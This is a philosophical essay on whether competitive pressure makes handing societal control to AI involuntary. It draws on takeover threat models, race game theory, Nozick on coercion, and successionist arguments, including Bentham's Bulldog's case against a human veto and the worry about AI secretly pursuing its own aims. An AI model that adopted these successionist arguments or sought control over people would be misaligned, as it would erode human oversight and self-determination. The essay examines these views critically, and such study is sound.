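# Whether handing control to AI under competitive pressure is voluntary

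## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, either in control of society or altogether. Some successionists say the change could be peaceful because humanity could choose it. That claim is harder to assess when people who are competing with one another hand control to AI. A company may let an AI system make its decisions only because a rival already does, and a state may do the same with its armed forces. Whether anyone has then chosen the outcome depends partly on the competition and partly on what makes a choice voluntary, which is an older philosophical question. Philosophers who study voluntariness mostly write about robbers, employers and patients, and seldom about AI.

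Suppose two companies compete in the same market. In both, the directors have always decided which research to fund and what strategy to follow, and AI systems have only advised them. Within a few months of each other, both boards give an AI system the final say over research and strategy. When journalists ask why, the directors of each company say they would have kept human control if the other company had. No government ordered the change. Neither company threatened the other, and neither AI system tricked or overpowered anyone.

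### Handover and seizure

The two boards each made a handover, which is a transfer to AI systems of decisions that people previously made, potentially including decisions about the future of society. The pressure the directors cite is competitive compulsion, which comes from what rivals do, or what people expect them to do, without anyone ordering or threatening the actor to hand over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes the same pressure on firms that still employ human managers, and says that refusal by these firms "courts immediate economic disadvantage".

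Job titles and signatures don't reliably show whether a handover has happened. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes decision-handoff from trust-handoff. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* summarises decision-handoff as AIs making decisions autonomously, or doing so in practice, and trust-handoff as AIs being able to ruin people who are trusting them not to. Kokotajlo treats both as matters of degree, and one can happen without the other. For example, a government might let AI systems automate AI research and enter the military without good evidence of their loyalty, yet still make its own decisions for some time. A reader's comment on the post describes a president who makes every decision himself but works from briefings and analyses supplied by an AI system, which starts to look like disguised decision-handoff. The two companies are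 an easier case because their boards openly gave up the final say.

Seizure is something else. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He sets aside other routes to disempowerment, such as a group of people using AI to seize power for themselves, or a world that becomes so complex through the use of AI that people can no longer understand or shape it. He also separates three conditions in which people might end up:

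- domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives;
- disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

A large enough handover would disenfranchise humanity by definition, even if everyone went on living comfortably. It is less clear whether it would also amount to domination. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the team but does not disempower it, because the players consent and the coach uses the power for their good. If consent is part of the reason, then the legitimacy of an AI system's power after a handover may depend on whether the people who handed it over really agreed. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate,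 and he leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable. He suggests it might even be just for humans to have little say in a mixed society of humans and AI systems with moral status, though it would not follow that people should create such a society.

Handover and seizure can also occur one after the other. Bales lists several claims that would help explain how AI systems could take over, including that humans will "voluntarily hand substantial power" to systems that pursue goals. He does not say what would make the handover voluntary. That matters a great deal for the two boards, though it hardly matters for a system that takes by force what nobody gave it.

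### Freedom, voluntariness, consent and blame

Each step from "nobody stopped them refusing" to "they chose it", then to "they agreed to it", and then to "they have only themselves to blame" needs its own argument, though it is easy to move from one to the next without giving any.

Freedom is the simplest of the four. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) adopts the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account, in which an agent is free to do something if nothing prevents them from doing it. In this sense, both boards were free to refuse.

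A choice is voluntary when others can credit it to the chooser as willing, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so. Olsaretti proposes that a person acts non-voluntarily if she acts as she does because she has no acceptable alternative. She judges acceptability by an objective standard, such as a decent level of well-being. Two of her examples show that freedom and voluntariness are different. Daisy wants to leave her city in the middle of a desert, but she stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, since nobody prevents her, yet she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy is unfree because she could not cross the fence around her city, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

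A company that hands control to AI because refusing would ruin it resembles Daisy. But Olsaretti and Colburn write about individuals, and their account needs some adjustment to apply to companies, which have no well-being of their own. One would have to consider the people whose livelihoods depend on the company, or find a different standard.

Valid consent is agreement that releases another party from a duty and so permits what would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. Unlike a voluntary choice, it therefore requires someone to receive the permission. Wendy stays in her city voluntarily without giving anyone permission to do anything. Even if the directors acted willingly, they may not have released anyone from a duty, and they could hardly have done so on behalf of employees or members of the public whom they never asked.

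Blame is distinct from all of these. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses Aristotle's sailors, who throw their cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. The act is theirs, but nobody blames them for it. Colburn finds Scanlon's theory of responsibility unclear, but this judgment about the sailors does not seem to depend on the theory. Someone can also be blamed without having acted voluntarily. Colburn considers an agent who sincerely but wrongly believes that she has no acceptable alternative, and who could have found out the truth earlier. He argues that her act is still non-voluntary, though others might hold her culpable for not having informed herself. A board that never tried to learn whether its rival would hold back might be in that position.

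Even an outright threat can be wrongful without excusing what the threatened person does or invalidating their consent. In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener imagines a person who threatens to break your window unless you kill someone. The threat may well count as wrongful interference, but it does not excuse the killing. A similar threat might also be too slight to invalidate your consent to a contract, since you may have other ways to escape it or to claim compensation later. Some theorists conclude that "coercion" has no single meaning across these contexts. Kiener reports that almost all of them assume coercion requires a person or group to do the coercing, and in the case of the two companies it is hard to say who that would be.

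### Advantage and defence

Both boards said that they would have kept human control if the other had. Whether that is credible depends on what each stood to gain, and a little game theory makes this precise. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the company's own payoff and the second is its rival's. Payoffs reflect everything a company cares about, and it prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

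In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs might be these:

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company hands over** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps human control, the company gets 4 by handing control to AI and 3 by keeping it. If the rival hands over control, the company gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping it. The company therefore does better by handing over control, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both hand over control and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had kept it. A board with these payoffs that says "we would have kept control if they had" is either mistaken about itself or lying, because it would have handed over control anyway to get 4 instead of 3.

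Now lower the payoff for handing over alone from 4 to 2 and leave the rest as it was:

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Company hands over** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. *Social dilemma for 30 years*, a survey of the field, also lists the names "stag hunt" and "trust dilemma". If the rival hands over control, the company still does better by following, getting 1 rather than 0. But if the rival keeps human control, the company now does better by keeping it too, getting 3 rather than 2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, joint control and joint handover, and joint handover is again worse for both. The directors' statement is true in this game.

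Trusting its rival can make keeping control the company's better choice in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival keeps human control. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping control has an expected payoff of 3*p*, while handing over has 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so handing over is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. In the assurance game, keeping control is again worth 3*p*, but handing over is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so the company should keep control if *p* is above one half. If joint control were worth 5 instead of 3, a probability above one quarter would be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the general point in *The Manhattan Trap*, which considers states that might race to build superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. They argue that the more mutual restraint is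 worth compared with a mutual race, the less certain each state has to be that the other will show restraint.

It also follows that expectations alone can produce a handover. Colburn describes Hilda, a bank manager who opens a safe because she wrongly believes that a robber's gun is loaded. On Olsaretti's definition, she still acts non-voluntarily. Two companies in an assurance game may each hand over control because they expect the other to, and their beliefs, unlike Hilda's, turn out to be true. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns of a similar risk in warfare, where governments may bring AI into critical decisions because the other side might be doing so, and the firms that sell the tools may have exaggerated the threat.

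Researchers on cooperation call the two incentives involved greed and fear. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, define greed as the gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and fear as the loss from cooperating when the partner does not. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not to emotions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the assurance game, fear is still 1, but greed is 2 − 3 = −1. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, classify games by the signs of these two numbers. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, while only fear is positive in the stag hunt.

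It therefore matters which game the companies are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company may hand over control to gain an advantage, and it would be strange to say that the chance of getting 4 compelled it to give up 3. Colburn holds that an option does not become unacceptable merely because another is far more profitable. A company that is unsure about its rival may well have both motives, and on Colburn's account an act is still voluntary if the agent had a sufficient reason for it other than avoiding unacceptable alternatives. In an assurance game, the only reason to hand over control is defence, which makes it a pure case of competitive compulsion and the hardest case for anyone who claims that humanity could choose its successors. How bad a payoff of 0 is remains unspecified, since it might mean bankruptcy or one poor year.

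It is also unclear which game real competitors are playing. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma if one accepts the assumptions that usually motivate racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model the game as depending on how large a lead one state has, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and above all how harmful it would be for everyone to lose control of the system. In their model, when the states are close rivals and think losing control would do little harm, the only stable outcome is a race. If they think it would do more harm, a mutual pause can also be stable, and the problem becomes one of trust.

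Neither paper is about companies that hand decisions to AI systems, but we can take a similar step with the tables. If we subtract 2 from both companies' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma wherever at least one of them hands over, to represent a shared danger, handing over alone yields 2. This is less than the 3 from joint control, which removes the motive of advantage. Yet a company whose rival has handed over still does better by following (−1) than by keeping control (−2). The shared danger therefore leaves the motive of defence as strong as before, unless the second handover adds enough danger to make following a mistake too.

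A demand that the other side show restraint is weak evidence of a defensive motive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might do well to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. In both tables, a company gains from its rival's restraint whatever it does itself. The tables differ in whether the company would show restraint in return.

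### Four positions

People who accept everything so far can still disagree about the two companies. Some think consent is not needed, so a handover could be right or good whether or not anyone chose it willingly. Others think a choice is voluntary if no one coerces it, so both boards are willing participants however hard the market pressed them. A third group thinks a choice is not voluntary if the chooser makes it for lack of an acceptable alternative, even when no one has threatened anybody. A fourth group thinks the answer depends on who receives control and which options are compared. On this view, a board might validly consent to AI control when the alternative is bankruptcy, but not when the alternative is a market in which both companies keep human control.

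## The successionist claim that humans could choose to be replaced

Successionists make two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. Control successionism is the view that AI systems should steer the future in place of people. Its mild forms only propose new ways of governing, such as using AI officials that nobody can bribe. In its strong form, humans would no longer make judgments and choices about the large questions, or even about how to run their own lives. Experiential successionism is about whose experiences make the world good or bad. Its supporters think a universe with only AI systems, and no humans or other organic life, could still have moral worth and might be better than a human future.

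Giving up control to AI is different from being replaced by it. People could live comfortably for centuries under AI government while remaining the beings whose experiences matter. They could also keep every decision in human hands but have fewer and fewer children, and so leave the planet to artificial descendants. The two boards gave up only control, and the AI systems they put in charge may not feel anything, so an argument that AI lives would be better than human lives does not justify what the boards did. Consent to giving up control would have to cover the transfer of authority over decisions, while consent to replacement would have to cover the end of the human line.

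### Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, thinks people should welcome succession. He gave his reasons in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. The argument runs as follows:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
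2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, though he counts humans augmented with AI, as well as AI systems, among the possible successors. He accepts that succession could turn out well or badly.

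Sutton's case for welcoming succession rests more on pride than on resignation. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he sees building a mind as a success in that effort. Plants, animals and humans reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas people design AI systems, which may go on to design others. Sutton ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a 2023 conference that people with different goals manage to live together, and that AI systems with their own goals might do the same. He thought it could be right to regard some of them as citizens, and wrong to keep powerful ones as slaves. He also said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

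In the 2025 interview, Patel compared shaping AI to raising children, whose parents teach them to be honest but don't plan their careers. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on. He then suggested that people might also seek change that is "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. He did not say who would have to agree, or what would make their agreement voluntary.

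### Whether an inevitable change can be voluntary

Sutton's first step describes the conditions in which competition compels companies to give up control. With no authority to hold both companies to human control, each board has to guess what the other will do, and may give up control it would rather have kept. This premise helps Sutton argue that succession will happen, but it is also a reason to doubt that people will choose it willingly.

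This is not quite a contradiction. In an assurance game, two companies that trust each other can both keep control without anyone supervising them. Sutton also leaves open how the most intelligent things will gain power. People might give it to them because they like the results or because their rivals have already done so, or AI systems might take it. His remark about voluntary change could then mean that he prefers one of these routes, though all of them end with AI in power.

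Whether a change is voluntary depends on why people make it, and Sutton's four steps include nothing about people's reasons. Suppose a small community slowly loses its language because each generation of parents teaches its children a little more of the language spoken in the next valley. The parents may do this gladly, out of love for their neighbours' songs and books, or they may do it because their children could not otherwise find work. An outsider could confidently predict the loss in either case without knowing whether it was voluntary.

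A successionist can reply that people may willingly accept what they cannot avoid. Olsaretti's Wendy, happy inside her fence, shows that this is possible. Humanity might be in her position, and the reply does rescue Sutton from inconsistency. It doesn't help with the two boards, though, because, if their directors are to be believed, both would rather have kept human control. (Whether someone can act willingly with no acceptable alternative is a separate dispute.)

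Willing acceptance could become more common. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that an ideology in favour of letting AI set humanity's goals might gain followers, and cites Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead. People who gave up control because they held such beliefs would be acting as willingly as Wendy, even if their judgment was poor. But people can only accept something willingly if they have some idea of what it is. Patel agreed with all four of Sutton's steps, yet pointed out that a Russian who wanted change under the tsar would still have had reason to ask what kind of change was on offer.

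When Sutton speaks of choice in the interview, he mostly means a choice of attitude. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as offspring whose achievements we celebrate or as strangers who horrify us. People could make that choice after a succession they had no influence over.

Accepting a successor because humans are finished anyway is also different from choosing one because it is better. *Why I am not a successionist* argues that if human extinction is nearly inevitable, it is worth trying to build a worthy successor, but that this is no reason to prefer one to our own descendants. Anyone who accepts a successor only because extinction seems certain has a reason to withdraw that acceptance if extinction turns out not to be certain. The post gives the example of chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees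 and take over the planet. The takeover is peaceful, but that does not mean the chimpanzees chose it.

Believing that succession is inevitable can also help to bring it about. In the assurance game from the previous section, a board should keep control if it thinks its rival more likely than not to do the same. If claims of inevitability lead the directors to lower that probability from 0.6 to 0.4, they should hand over instead. When both boards reason this way, both hand over, and the prediction looks correct partly because they believed it. A handover is therefore poor evidence that restraint was never possible. This does not refute Sutton, who is talking about the long run, not a single market.

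Sutton's political views make his condition harder to meet. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a keynote speech in which he opposed calls for centralised control, including letters calling for a pause in AI and proposals to limit its computing power. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he added that humans are often bad at it. But a binding agreement is one of the few ways for competitors to hold back without losing to each other, so anyone who wants the change to be voluntary has some reason to keep that option open for people who would use it. Sutton could answer that an enforced pause would be imposed on people who would gladly hand over control today. That is true, so unless decentralised cooperation works, a rule of "nothing imposed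 on anyone" can't be satisfied once eager and reluctant people share a market.

He also told Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or the state, so they have less to lose than it seems. That may be true, but the succession would hardly give them a say. Making this argument also means giving up the claim that humans could choose to be replaced, which leaves only the question of whether the successor would govern better.

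### Succession justified by the successor

Several successionists start from that question and treat consent as, at most, a limit on how the change may come about. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella calls the AI he hopes for a "worthy successor". According to a WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, his test is whether the system is so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. On the page for his interview *Joscha Bach*, Faggella writes of intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

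Both phrases set a standard for the successor without requiring anyone to ask the people it would replace. A patient might prefer one surgeon to another if she knew their records, but that does not authorise the one she prefers to operate on her. The test also depends on what the successor is compared with. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a symposium on Faggella's idea that there is "an option out there where AI is just a tool for us", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. Someone who would prefer a worthy successor to humanity as it is now might not prefer it to humanity with very good tools.

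While Faggella is mostly concerned with who is in control, the philosopher Derek Shiller focuses on whose lives go well. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes the most careful argument for experiential succession. It starts from a premise most people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. This seems to hold even when our choice affects who will be born. For example, a policy that warms the planet may also change which people come to exist. The people who suffer from it would then not have existed without it, yet the policy still seems wrong.

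Shiller then argues that if we accept this, we should also accept that we ought to improve future lives greatly when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. If each choice brings different people into existence, neither choice raises or lowers any particular person's well-being, so the objection that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it does not apply. We can only compare a future with more well-being to a future with less, and he sees no reason to treat moving toward the first differently from moving away from the second.

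Shiller adds two assumptions: that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, and that they will be able to leave out traits that make human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. Because resources are limited, he concludes that once artificial creatures can live much better lives than humans while using fewer resources, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them. When critics suggest improving humans instead, he replies that starting afresh will probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. He suggests keeping a few small human communities to satisfy those who value humans for the sake of diversity.

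Shiller's reasons for replacing humanity do not depend on consent, but he accepts that consent limits how it may be done. He says his proposal does not justify "forcibly bringing about such a change" against the wishes of people now alive, and he has in mind a gradual decline in births. He also allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final decision with parents. He does not claim that humanity has an obligation to let itself be replaced, only that doing so would be the good and decent thing to do.

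The fullest recent case for handing over control comes from the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that AI systems could far surpass people in virtue and intelligence, and make decisions as fast as rapid technological change will demand. He wants systems that study moral arguments and change their priorities when the arguments are good, rather than systems with a fixed copy of today's values, because every past society made serious moral mistakes and ours probably does too.

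If there are moral truths, he hopes such systems would find them and bring about a world close to the best one possible. If there are none, the systems could work out a compromise between the moral views that people would reach on reflection. He expects neither outcome if humans stay in control. He guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world humans keep steering would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

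He would not hand over most decisions yet. He first wants strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing their own aims, and that they are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, remain willing to revise their values and are vastly more intelligent than we are. He also wants them to have proved themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company. The two boards might have been carrying out a test of this kind, but each was hurrying to keep up with the other and neither was waiting for the results.

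Some of the routes to AI control that he would welcome involve agreement. Groups with different moral views might strike a bargain to let AI decide, each expecting the decisions to go its way. Other routes need no deliberate choice to hand over power. If people gave political rights to digital minds, the digital minds might become so numerous that they outvoted humans, much as each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should. He says an early handover should ideally be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take back control. In a Forethought podcast, he discusses whether people should keep that option or bind themselves to the handover.

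But he would not give humans a veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also expects that people have already made the moral changes they minded least, so the remaining mistakes are the ones they would most resist correcting. So his case against a veto is strongest for the changes people would be most likely to veto.

### What each view loses if the handover is not voluntary

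Anyone who defends succession on the grounds that humans chose it loses that defence if the choice was not voluntary. Sutton partly relies on this defence. His prediction would be unaffected, and he might still be proud of what people had built, but an unwilling handover would not be the kind of change he asked for. He could still call the handover voluntary by adopting a theory on which choices made under competition are voluntary, but he would then have to accept whatever else that theory counts as voluntary.

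Faggella, Shiller and Bentham's Bulldog didn't rely on consent, so their reasons still stand, but competition can undermine them in other ways. A race puts the system that wins the market in charge, and winning a market doesn't make a system a worthy successor. Shiller's argument requires that living people lose comparatively little, and he accepts that the last humans would have to live in relative comfort, which a ruinous contest between states would hardly allow. In an earlier post, *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog writes that we should not let the "accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors" transform the universe. All three could therefore criticise the two boards for choosing badly or too soon without mentioning consent, but that complaint would disappear if the systems turned out to be excellent.

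Shiller's ban on force is hard to apply to competition. Suppose companies run by AI bid up the price of land and energy until most people feel they cannot afford children. The population would shrink gradually, much as he proposes, but against people's wishes, even though nobody had forced anyone. *Eigenism* (2026) warns of this kind of replacement, in which economic forces slowly erode human influence. Shiller's restriction permits it if only force is ruled out. If the restriction also rules out acting against people's wishes, he needs to explain what counts as going along willingly, and consent matters more to his view than his argument for replacement suggests.

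Defenders of succession also need an answer to people who refuse it, and one answer is that refusing is a prejudice. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google cofounder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Shiller likewise compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Even if they are right, a refusal made for bad reasons can still bind other people. A doctor, for example, is not allowed to operate on a patient who declines surgery out of superstition. To override a refusal, defenders of succession would have to show that the person had no right to make it.

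Another answer is that the successor would be better than humans, so people who refuse are blocking something enormously good. This argument requires great confidence in the successor. In a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could, even in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He expects AI systems to come closer to those answers than humans would either way. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) objects that the arguments for moral truth are "certainly not enough to stake the future of humanity on", and that such truths, if they exist, might not be good for humans.

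How to measure the gain is also uncertain. *Eigenism* imagines a hundred trillion barely happy AI minds whose total happiness exceeds that of human civilisation. It denies that this would justify replacing humans with them, because it holds that well-being has moral weight only when it is connected to the lives of others. The example does not apply to Shiller's proposal, in which each artificial creature would live better than we do. The theory is more of a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests filling space with as many happy digital minds as possible. Those minds would be extremely happy, but *Eigenism* would give them little weight if they were interchangeable and disconnected.

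The best answer to people who refuse to be replaced is that their choice affects more than their own lives. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future minds to be digital, and argues that human control would exclude them from politics far more thoroughly than a handover would exclude humans. If he is right, humans who veto a handover resemble a ruling class that refuses to extend the vote, which it has no right to do. But the argument is much weaker before these minds exist, because people who decline to create them disenfranchise nobody. Bales's caution also applies here, since a mixed society could be just without being one that people should create.

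## The view that a choice no one coerces is voluntary

Neither board can name anyone who made it give up control, so on a common view the directors chose the handover, however much they disliked it. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave two accounts that support this view. In a 1969 essay he explained when one person coerces another. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he explained when other people's actions make a choice non-voluntary, without requiring that they make a threat. The difference matters because a rival that threatens nobody may still have no right to act as it does.

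### Threats and baselines

In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson (2008) divides the 1969 account into conditions on the coercer and conditions on the person coerced. The coercer threatens to bring about some consequence in order to make the other person act or hold back, and believes the threat will work. The other person knows about the threat, expects to be worse off defying it than giving in, and gives in at least partly to avoid the consequence.

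A rival that hands control to AI does not meet the conditions for being a coercer. A robber threatens you to get your wallet, but the rival makes no threat and doesn't want the other company to follow. As both payoff tables showed, a company that has handed over control does better if the other company holds back.

The company that sells the AI systems is a better candidate for the role of coercer. Suppose its salesman tells one firm's board that he will sell to a rival instead if the board doesn't buy. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Whether someone would be worse or better off depends on the starting point, which Nozick called the baseline.

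Nozick used two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen, and when they conflicted he chose the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer. Suppose a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to spare him tomorrow in return for some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but Nozick counts it as a threat because the owner ought not to beat him at all. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally, the dealer should not supply the drug, so by that standard the addict loses nothing by refusing. Nozick still calls the proposal a threat, because the addict would normally get the dose for $20 alone.

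If the salesman sells to anyone who pays, the rival would have bought the system anyway, and he is only warning the board. If he would otherwise have left the rival alone, refusing leaves the board worse off than normal, which looks like a threat. But comparing an outcome with what normally happens would also make some ordinary business count as a threat. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a course handout, explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. One could reply that the merchant is entitled to set his own prices, but that is a claim about his rights.

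### What other people have a right to do

Nozick argued in 1974 that a person whose options are limited by nature still chooses voluntarily, as when someone walks because he cannot fly. When other people limit the options, he argued, whether the choice is voluntary depends on whether those people "had the right to act as they did".

Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. Everyone agrees on how to rank the members of the other sex, from A to Z and from A′ to Z′. A and A′ marry each other. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but they marry each other instead. This continues down the line until Z and Z′ must either marry each other or stay single. Each would rather have had any of the other twenty-five. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because the people they would have preferred had every right to refuse them.

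He applies the same reasoning to a worker, also called Z, who must work or starve. Z chooses to work voluntarily if the people whose choices left Z in this position acted voluntarily and within their rights, and if the same is true of the people who shaped their options, and so on back to A.

Suppose twenty-six companies in one market, A to Z, hand control to AI in alphabetical order. A's directors do it because they like the results. B's directors would rather have stayed in a market run by people, but A's decision has ruled that out, so they follow. Eventually only Z still has human managers, and it must hand over control or go bankrupt. Z's directors would most like people to run every company, but that would require their rivals' cooperation, just as B in the marriage example needed A′'s cooperation to marry her. On this view, if A to Y each acted voluntarily and within their rights,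 Z also hands over control voluntarily, however bad bankruptcy would be.

Z can't complain that its rivals took its customers either. Nozick imagines a suitor his wife would have married if she had not preferred Nozick, partly for intelligence and good looks he had done nothing to earn. Nozick got in the suitor's way, but he does not think the suitor has a legitimate complaint. Being a more attractive partner is not like stealing. In the same way, a company run by AI may ruin Z simply by selling people something they like better.

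In the marriage example, A and A′ got their first choice, so we can call their choices voluntary without asking about anyone else's. The two boards are harder to judge. In an assurance game, each board may hand over control only because it expects the other to. Whether each acted voluntarily then depends on whether the other did, and we could consistently say that both did or that neither did. Nozick could decide between these answers by asking only whether each company acted within its rights. If both did, both handovers are voluntary, even though each board acted out of fear of the other and neither got what it wanted.

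### Why there might have to be a coercer

*Employment, Coercion, and Voting*, a post on a libertarian blog, describes Sally, who dislikes her job at a big corporation but can't find another she would like. When one person coerces another, we can blame the coercer and may be justified in stopping him. Some people conclude that Sally is not coerced, since nobody is making her stay and there is no one to blame or stop. The post questions this conclusion because Sally still acts against her preferences as a result of how society works. It suggests that anyone who objects to calling this coercion can call it "shcoercion" instead.

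Anderson has a better reason to insist on a coercer. He argues that most recent theories treat the coercer as a kind of natural disaster that fixes the victim's options, and otherwise ignore the coercer. Real coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses and raise their demands when it suits them, and giving in may strengthen them for next time. Being in someone else's power is also often more degrading than being at the mercy of nature, even when natural conditions require a greater sacrifice.

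Most of this is missing from the case of the two companies. Neither picked the other as a victim or demanded anything from it. But here too, giving in doesn't end the pressure. If the rival later lets its AI system act without any human review, the company will have to respond again, even though nobody planned this.

Even if no one coerced the boards, they may not have acted voluntarily. Anderson's argument is about coercion, and a choice might be non-voluntary for some other reason, as Daisy's is in her desert. He also denies that coercion must involve a wrong. A police officer who threatens a mugger to make him release his victim uses much the same technique as the mugger. Anderson thinks both coerce, though only the mugger acts wrongly. So although he agrees with Nozick that coercion needs a coercer, he does not think we must settle questions of rights before we can identify one.

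*Coercion as enforcement*, also by Anderson, separates a narrow idea of coercion, as the use of force and threats based on it, from the broader idea that any threat can coerce if it pressures someone's will. He thinks the narrower idea is more fundamental. On that idea, a government that threatens to invade its neighbour unless the neighbour puts AI in charge of its army is coercing it, while the salesman is probably not coercing anyone.

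### Agreement in an imperfect world

Another argument for the view is that rejecting it would cast doubt on many ordinary agreements, since people usually agree to things in conditions that are harsh, unfair or both. Enoch (2024) warns in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that if background injustice can undermine consent, almost all consent in the real world may be invalid. Suppose an unjust planning law keeps housing scarce, and a tenant signs an expensive lease because she can find nothing cheaper. It would be strange to say that she never agreed to pay the rent. But if a harsh market is enough to invalidate Z's agreement to its handover, her agreement to the lease may be invalid too.

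This is a good reason not to say that every bad background spoils consent, but it does not show that none does. It is also a problem for Nozick. He can easily handle merely harsh conditions, because scarcity violates nobody's rights. But the options people have today owe a great deal to conquest, theft and slavery, and he says that Z chooses voluntarily only where everyone else has acted within their rights. He needs a way to decide which violations matter. Perhaps they are those that took away an option the chooser would otherwise have had. Sabotage of Z's data centre last month would then count, while a conquest three centuries ago usually would not.

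The view also fits how control might pass to AI. Owners are free to choose who runs their companies, customers to buy from the companies they prefer, and savers to invest where they expect the best return. If companies run by AI do better, they could come to own most of the economy without anyone stealing or cheating.

Nozick's best-known example is similar. Fans gladly pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes much richer than they are. Wysocki (2020) explains in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism* that Nozick's point was that any distribution of income must be just if it results from voluntary transfers. Nozick was not thinking of AI, but if we replace Chamberlain with companies run by AI, the same reasoning could justify a world in which people own very little. Some libertarians would even let people make such a transfer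 permanent. Wysocki notes that Walter Block thinks a person may legitimately sell himself into slavery.

But a board may give away only its own authority over research and strategy, not the public's say over society's future, which never belonged to the board. It is also unclear whether an AI system could receive anything by transfer. Nozick suggests, tentatively, that my right to deal with someone depends on their having a matching right to deal with me. If an AI system has no rights, a company that puts it in charge has not transferred anything to it. The company still owns the system and has the right to switch it off, even if it can no longer do so.

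### The prisoner who stays voluntarily

Olsaretti and another political philosopher, G. A. Cohen, objected that Nozick's test gives the wrong answer about prisoners. Suppose a court rightly sends a man to prison, and his guards act within their rights when they keep him there. If only wrongful limits on his options can make his stay non-voluntary, he stays voluntarily. Wysocki quotes Olsaretti's more general point that, for Nozick, people whose choices are limited by others acting within their rights have not had their freedom constrained.

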